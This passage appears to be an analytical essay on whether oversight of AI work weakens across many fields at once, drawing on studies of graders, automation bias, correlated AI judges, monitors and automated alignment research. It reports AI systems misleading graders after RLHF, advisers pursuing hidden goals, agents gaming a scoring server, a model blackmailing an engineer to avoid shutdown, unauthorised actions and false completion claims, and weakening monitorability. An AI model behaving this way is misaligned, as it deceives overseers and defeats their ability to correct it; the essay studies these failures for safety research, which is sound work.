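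Narayanan would add the consequences of errors to this classification. He argues in the Asterisk conversation that they help explain why AI agents that write research reports have been more useful than those that shop. A reader can discard a bad report, but an agent that buys the wrong ticket has already spent the money. Even when two tasks are equally easy to check afterwards, there may be time to correct a mistake in only one of them.

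### When half the attempts fail

Two AI systems can have the same success rate but differ in how easily people notice their failures. Suppose each completes half of its ten-hour tasks, so they have the same time horizon. When the first system fails, its program will not start, so the user knows to try again. If attempts succeed independently, the user has a 94% chance of getting a working program within four tries. When the second system fails, its program runs but gives wrong results, so the user may accept the first result every time and be wrong in half of the cases.

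Real failures are not independent, so retrying helps less than this. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even a user who could see every failure would have to do about a third of these tasks some other way.

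The Center for AI Safety found that, for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied a realistic picture that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show had no surface textures and badly formed shapes. Although the task was the same length either way, a client would have rejected the work after opening both files but thought it was good after opening only the picture.

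Researchers could measure visibility directly by applying METR's method to graders. They could run Leike's planted-flaw test on work of different lengths and plot grader informativeness against the time a human would need to do the work. The graders' time horizon would be the length at which informativeness fell to a chosen level, such as 0.5. Comparing it with the AI system's horizon for the same type of task would show how close a crossing was, which neither the subject nor the AI system's success rate can show alone.

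## Limits all human graders share, and the argument for a broad wave

If researchers measured graders' time horizons, they might find similar values in very different fields, because all graders share human limits. A lawyer and a biologist know different things, but both read a few hundred words a minute, lose concentration after a few hours, can keep only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once, and tend to believe what is well written.

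The argument for a broad wave is that a better general-purpose model pushes graders against these shared limits in every subject at once, because it produces longer and more fluent work in all of them. Graders who turn to AI for help get it from the same few models that produced the work, and those models tend to make the same mistakes. Grading should therefore weaken in many fields together, whatever tools and experts each field has. There is good evidence that people are weak graders of AI work, but less evidence that their grading weakens across fields at the same time.

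### Why checking is hard in any field

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the mental effort of checking in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Unlike people writing a report, who usually know when they have finished, people checking one don't know whether it contains an error, what the error would look like or when to stop looking. They have to correct any mistake they find and check again, and the time can feel wasted if they find none. Feigh also cites research showing that people remember what they wrote far better than what they only read, and that text seems more credible when it is easy to read.

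Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Feigh compares the problem to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they stop expecting to find anything. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of good work. The reviewer catches half of the flaws when one piece in ten is bad, but only a quarter when one in a hundred is. As the AI system improves, the reviewer's informativeness (the share of flaws caught minus the share of good work rejected) falls from 0.45 to 0.20, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and has no more work to do. This could happen in any field where AI becomes more reliable, which makes it one of the better reasons to expect a broad wave.

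The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations from the AI system made people rely on it more. Explanations helped when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone, but oversight was already least likely to fail in those cases. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance.

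Some people are more prone to this bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an easy identification task. It estimates that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, experience with AI and beliefs about it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that the bias may also depend on how complex the AI's output is to verify. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. This shared bias could therefore do much more damage in some fields than in others.

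### People checking a model that is usually right

In an early test of assisted graders in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering factual questions from many subjects and questions about long passages they had little time to read. On both tests, the assisted people did substantially better than the model alone or people without help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and offered a less hopeful explanation. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and there are fewer of those with each new model.

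Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants knew little about the subjects. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the invented language Lojban. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. They got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted all the model's original answers, they would have got 75%.

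These results let us estimate how informative the participants were as graders. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases and right in 576. Participants chose the correct option in 72 of the 192, so their overall score implies that they missed it in about 103 of the 576. They therefore accepted about 82% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones, for an informativeness of about 0.2. Their own contribution was smaller, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's messages had included arguments for the correct option.

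Participants could thus tell good answers from bad ones slightly better than chance, yet they made the final answers worse. With two options, overruling a model helps only if the share of its answers that are right is below

$$\frac{1-f}{(1-f)+(1-s)}$$

which is about 68% for these participants. They would have improved on a model that was right 60% of the time, but they did worse than one that was right 75% of the time. A grader whose skill stays the same can therefore become a hindrance as AI improves, and one new model could push several fields past that point. The grader's judgments might still have some value in training, since informativeness stays above zero.

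Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong.

A second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw the model's answer first, and half also got a model-written list of points to check. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, an insignificant difference. Ten other people with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

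After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and people who confirm those statements may come to trust the conclusion too.

In the researchers' statistical model, there was no measurable variation between the subjects beyond the differences between individual questions. That fits the idea of a shared limit, although there were only four subjects, and the researchers had looked for hard questions in all of them. The participants also weren't specialists, the AI models were old, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help. The experiments are therefore better evidence about simple forms of assistance than about the best a well-equipped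 team could do.

### Training on human approval

RLHF could make these weaknesses worse, because a model rewarded for approval may learn to give answers that look right but aren't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on reading and programming. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. For reading, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. For programming, they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, to imitate hurried human graders.

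| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On reading questions, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests the graders wrote. Because the tasks are so different, the results suggest that training on approval might weaken graders in most fields.

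Later work casts doubt on how large the effect is. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. When the reviewers fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human graders or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. They still consider the danger plausible, especially for future models.

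The flawed experiment may still be informative, because it resembles a field where evidence is missing. The model learned to persuade when it had little chance of learning to be accurate, and it became more accurate once it could read the passage. If that holds more generally, training on approval will do the most harm in fields where evidence is scarce, such as long-term policy, and much less where evidence is easy to get. That difference would count against a single wave, but one repaired experiment is only weak evidence for it.

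*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses in one test received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. On political questions, its use of vague qualifiers, or "weasel words", rose by about 9.8%.

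### When an AI system sets out to persuade

A model can also mislead people on purpose. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions after discussing each with an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, picked an investment fund, recommended a business strategy and decided how much of their computer a coding agent could read. In two of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a high-fee fund.

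Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time. Some participants would have made that choice anyway, so persuasion does not account for the whole figure. The rates were similar across the four kinds of decision, as we would expect if people's resistance to persuasion depended little on the subject. None of the participants was a specialist, though, and an experienced recruiter might have been harder to fool about job candidates.

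Other participants had help from a "warden", a second, weaker model that watched the conversation and sent them private warnings. It cut the advisers' success rate by 35 percentage points, to 30.4%. The warden also raised false alarms, and participants followed honest advisers 8.6 points less often. If we treat these decisions as grades on the advice, the warden raised the participants' informativeness by about 0.26, because their acceptance of bad advice fell about 26 points more than their acceptance of good advice.

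This large improvement from a cheap tool suggests that a shared weakness can be remedied without a more capable overseer. The tool would be less useful against a model that could evade the warden, which the experiment did not test. Graders in every field can also read the reasoning that models write out before answering, but that reasoning is becoming less informative, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

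### AI graders that make the same mistakes

A helper is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine AI judges on answers from a range of models and found that all of them gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

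Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in a larger set of models, including some with no known connection to each other. This is bad for oversight, because people will most want to rely on AI graders when models are too capable for people to check alone.

Using more judges does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

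$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors even more alike.

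Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this kind of task. That suggests people's errors are more varied, but the correct answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as correct, so the tests cannot detect the shared human errors that matter most to the argument for a wave.

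Choosing a judge from another developer helps less than we might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both will accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

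If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both will accept 2.1%. The researchers also trained simple detectors to read the models' internal signals. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate rose slightly.

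Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models that both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true must share a mistake, because the statements contradict each other. But if both models label only the false statement as true, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

All this evidence concerns models that make the same mistake on the same question, not graders in several fields failing at the same time. Two models could share every error in chemistry while chemists had plenty of laboratory tests to catch them. Correlated errors still make a wave more likely, because they weaken AI grading, a remedy that people in every field are counting on. If a shared fault made AI graders unreliable, the programmers, doctors and lawyers who depended on them would all lose that help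 at once.

### What groups and instruments can do

Few important judgments depend on one person's memory. Researchers keep records, hospitals use checklists, and the volunteers who checked the Riemann proof divided the work. So when an organisation can split work into parts that people can check separately, an individual's limits are a poor guide to what it can judge.

Adding graders can make a group more likely to accept a wrong answer if the same argument persuades most of them. Suppose nine people judge a wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each person has a 47% chance of accepting it, the group accepts it 43% of the time. If a more persuasive model raises each person's chance to 70%, the group accepts it 90% of the time. Voting protects against mistakes that a minority would make but amplifies those that most people would make. A group does better if one member who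 finds a real flaw can show it to the others.

Persuasion doesn't change the result of a formal check or a measured outcome. A fluent explanation has no effect on whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof or on where a hurricane goes. People still choose which theorem to prove and which outcome to measure, and a persuasive model could influence those choices. But there is usually much less to review in those choices than in the work itself, so graders can give them more attention.

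### Whether the limits are reached together

AI models' skills tend to improve together, as the common factor in their benchmark scores shows, but the strain on graders also depends on how people use the models. Some programmers already get more AI-written code than they can read. A government office that receives one AI-written memo a week has plenty of time to read it, though it may lack the evidence to judge it. An improvement that doubled the length of the AI's work would immediately add to the programmers' backlog but might make little difference to the office.

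Still, when shared limits are the main constraint, crossing dates should be close together. Suppose AI is equally capable in two fields. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the fields would reach their crossing dates two years apart only if graders in one could check tasks about 100 times as long as graders in the other could. Professions don't differ nearly that much in how fast people read or how long they can concentrate. If the cadets' twofold advantage in resisting wrong advice carried over to the length of work they could check, it would delay the crossing by less than four months.

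Instruments can easily make a hundredfold difference, as Lean's kernels did with the Riemann proof. A broad wave of oversight failures is therefore most plausible in fields that depend on unaided judgment, such as business strategy, public policy and research planning. It could leave out mathematics and weather forecasting entirely.

More fields could join that group as AI relieves their shortages. If AI reviewers ease the shortage of time in software and AI judges ease the shortage of specialists in medicine, programmers and doctors will both spend more of their day deciding whether to believe one AI system's report on another's work. The main limit in both fields could then become people's attention and their ability to resist fluent arguments.

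## Whether lessons from early domains carry over to later ones

If the same human limits weaken grading in many fields, a remedy that works in one field might work in others. Programmers could then solve a problem before policy advisers face it. But if every field needs its own remedy, extra time between failures is much less useful.

Three things might carry over from early domains to later ones. People might reuse a grading method, such as planting flaws to test reviewers. A model trained to behave well in domains with good graders might also behave well in domains with poor ones. And organisations might keep habits, such as paying outsiders to look for faults, that they formed after an early failure.

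The evidence that a lesson carries over would depend on the kind of lesson. A grading method carries over if it makes graders' judgements more informative in a new field without much rebuilding. Trained behaviour carries over if a model misbehaves less in situations unlike those in its training. A habit carries over if organisations that have it catch faults in a new field sooner than those without it.

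All three tests need someone who knows which work was good, so nobody can run them in a field where grading has already failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two substitutes. Researchers can give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, then use the experts' verdicts to see whether a method helped. They can also use finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended.

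### Which grading methods travel

The methods that give the most assurance in early domains tend to depend on special features of those domains.

| Method | What it needs | Where it could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A formal statement that people trust | Other mathematics and parts of software |
| Training an adversary, as in Go | An automatic score and unlimited attempts | Programs with thorough tests |
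| Backtesting | Many similar past cases with known outcomes | Common diseases with standard treatments |
| Planted flaws | Someone who can make a realistic flaw | Most fields that still have good experts |
| A second model that warns the user | A model that the first one cannot fool | Most fields, for as long as that holds |
| Interpretability | Internal signals that mean the same thing in every subject | Possibly all fields |

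Testing graders with planted flaws carries over easily to new domains. A hospital can put a wrong dose into a patient summary much as a software team can put a bug into a program. But the method only measures how well graders catch flaws and doesn't help them improve. It is also harder to use in domains with less clear standards, such as business strategy, where experts may disagree about whether a change made a strategy worse.

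### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, is the main candidate for oversight that needs no subject expertise. A reviewer who knew no chemistry could catch an invented measurement if the model's internal activity showed that it was invented.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough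 to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

The need for these tools is growing because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

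Even a reliable monitor of this kind would miss honest mistakes. Suppose graders in some field accept good and bad work equally often, and their organisation adds a monitor that looks for signs of deception. The monitor catches 80% of deceptive work and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. If half of the bad work is deceptive, the monitor alone has an informativeness of 0.375. If only a tenth is deceptive and the rest contains honest mistakes, the figure is 0.075. Interpretability could therefore improve oversight a lot where models mislead people, but only a little where a model has learned something false.

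Researchers could test whether the signals carry over by building a detector from mathematical answers and trying it on medical questions with known diagnoses. Success would be encouraging, but the detector might still fail on a five-year research plan.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Another approach is to accept that human grades will be poor and study what a capable model learns from them. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for human graders. They trained a much stronger model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and found that the stronger model usually did better than the small one, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Using answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, they got GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

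A strong model may already have most of the knowledge a task requires, so the labels mainly need to show it which task to do. Random errors in the labels are hard to imitate because they follow no pattern, but the model can more easily learn consistent errors, such as those produced by people's shared biases.

Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

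If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a related idea in which the labels are correct but cover only easy tasks. A developer might train a model on short programs that people can check and hope that it writes long ones to the same standard. If this worked, graders could keep checking the tasks they can still judge well.

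### AI agents that study the problem

Early in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The teacher and student were small open models whose task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

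Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were partly practicing on the test, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer programs. The programming task also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, since the training problems were easy to medium and many of the final test problems were very hard. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

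| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second method | not reported here | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The second method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics. So a method's success on a new task depended on whether that task had the feature the method used. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, scores rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea and suspect that they applied it too simply.

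The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and worked out the true label from whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers could do this because the methods were still understandable, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

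Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then studied ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In all ten cases, the agents' top-scoring methods improved on the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised against only one benchmark. The online version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

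In an early trial with larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, although the unfinished model had already received some alignment training and the score covered only the ten failures.

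If agents can find a remedy in days, failures a few months apart might leave enough time to respond. But these agents worked quickly because a program could score every attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. So far, AI has shortened the search for remedies mainly where good measurements already exist.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

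Developers hope that training a model to be honest and restrained on tasks they can grade will also affect how it behaves on tasks they can't, because grading matters less if the model behaves well where nobody can check it.

Claude 4's good behaviour in conversation did not fully carry over to situations where it could use tools. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. When Anthropic gave the model control of tools in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later looked for ways to improve the model's behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*.

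The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model did nothing wrong. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this data.

A less direct method worked just as well. In the new training data, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so it never had to choose whether to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained to give advice also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut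 the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on cases that resembled the test could also hide problems that remained elsewhere, because it lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour, with varied examples, works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier results included both a success and a failure to generalise, and Lindsey's account suggests that the success is not yet typical. Anthropic had used the improved methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet in 2026 some Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.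 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

Behaviour can also change when models work together. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Even if training makes each agent behave well alone, teams might therefore need to be tested separately.

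A model's good character cannot replace a grader's skill, because an honest model can still give a patient bad advice if it has the facts wrong. Honesty does help if the model flags the answers it is unsure about, since graders can then focus on those.

### How correct-looking research could produce a wrong conclusion

Alignment research is an especially important later domain because developers may use its conclusions to decide whether to release more capable systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that handing this research to AI agents could go badly wrong even if none of them tries to sabotage it.

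The argument starts with a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers need this estimate to be accurate as well as reassuring.

Many steps towards that estimate are fuzzy. Researchers cannot safely test a dangerous system by giving it real power, so they use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much evidence each result provides about the new system. People have often stayed wrong about such questions for a long time. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds.

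Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a batch of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 of the 100. If training removes errors at the same rates, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch only 9 of those 26.

This example also shows a limit of the argument. The number of errors that reviewers miss falls from 26 to 17, so the research has improved even though reviewers have become worse at finding its errors. But if agents then produce ten times as much research of the same quality, reviewers will miss 170 errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

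Researchers then have to combine their evidence. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

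Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and so are their human reviewers. The assessment could therefore be far too confident. Human research has the same weaknesses, but agents could make them worse by producing more evidence than people can examine and, eventually, arguments that people cannot follow.

Nobody has observed this whole chain of events, but current models provide evidence for parts of it. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument depends on whether models' honesty improves faster than their errors become hard to see.

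### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith's more hopeful 2025 argument depends on automating the research in the right order, starting with experiments that people can check. By running enough of these experiments, AI agents could improve interpretability, scalable oversight methods and the understanding of how training generalises. People could then use these advances to judge conceptual work they cannot yet judge, such as deciding whether a kind of evidence would show that a system is safe.

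The agents that studied weak-to-strong generalisation are an early example of that first stage. Wen and colleagues, including Jan Leike, published that study before the UK AI Security Institute made its argument, so they do not respond to it, but they express a similar hope. They argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let developers extend automated research to problems with no measurable outcome. In their view, the main shortage would then be good evaluations, which people would have to design so that agents could not game them.

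The disagreement is about how researchers could know that the new tools worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if nobody can grade a hard task, nobody can directly measure whether training on easy tasks has carried over to it. Breaking the hard task into parts may help, but some parts will still need difficult judgments, and people have to combine the answers without overlooking errors the answers share.

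Carlsmith's plan requires only that the parts of a problem be easier than the whole, which seems achievable in many cases. Researchers could test the tools on tasks that experts can grade but ordinary reviewers cannot. If a tool repeatedly brought the reviewers' grades close to the experts' across very different subjects, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat in a new one. How much to trust it is itself a conceptual question, so people would still have to use some of their own judgment.

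### Habits that organisations can keep

Some practices have already moved between fields. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic uses them to find ways around its models' safeguards against misuse. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an automated system that could find at least as many weaknesses as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its safeguards against biological weapons.

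The practice of offering bounties carried over easily because an attack on a safeguard either succeeds or fails. A bounty for weak arguments in a government's economic strategy would be harder to run, since the judges would have to decide which criticisms were right.

Scientists also have a useful habit of writing down a method before seeing its results. Chen and colleagues required their agents to do this in short papers that the agents could not later change. One separate AI monitor compared each paper with the code, and another looked for cheating after the runs, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Many organisations could adopt similar rules for AI-written forecasts or research plans without an automatic score, although a complete record would not show whether a plan was wise.

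Anthropic had described both of the alignment problems behind its 2026 incidents in earlier reports on its models, and it changed its security and alignment practices after the incidents. This is evidence that organisations learn from failures, but also that a written warning may not be enough to make them act.

### What an early failure can teach

An early failure can show other fields which signs to look for, such as reviewers approving work without comment, or good results on familiar tests alongside poor results on new ones. It also gives people practice in responding while the damage is still limited, and it supplies data. When programmers confirm that a reviewer missed a bug, they can use that example to train people and AI graders, and hospitals could collect missed errors in the same way.

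People would learn more from several early failures than from one. In both the blackmail study and the study of ten alignment failures, varied training carried over better than training against a single test. Likewise, a remedy developed in mathematics, software and medicine would have a better chance of working in public policy than one developed in mathematics alone. But people can draw on several domains this way only if the failures come far enough apart in time.

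Success in the early domains could also make people too confident. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Current models are still weak enough for people to catch many of their faults, so good results with them are weaker evidence about models that people cannot check.

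The record of past remedies could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a new oversight method works in four fields where outcomes quickly expose bad work, and fails in two where they don't. Nobody would notice the two failures, so an organisation reviewing all six fields would count six successes. It might then rely on the method in a seventh field with slow outcomes, even though the method had failed in the two fields most like that one.
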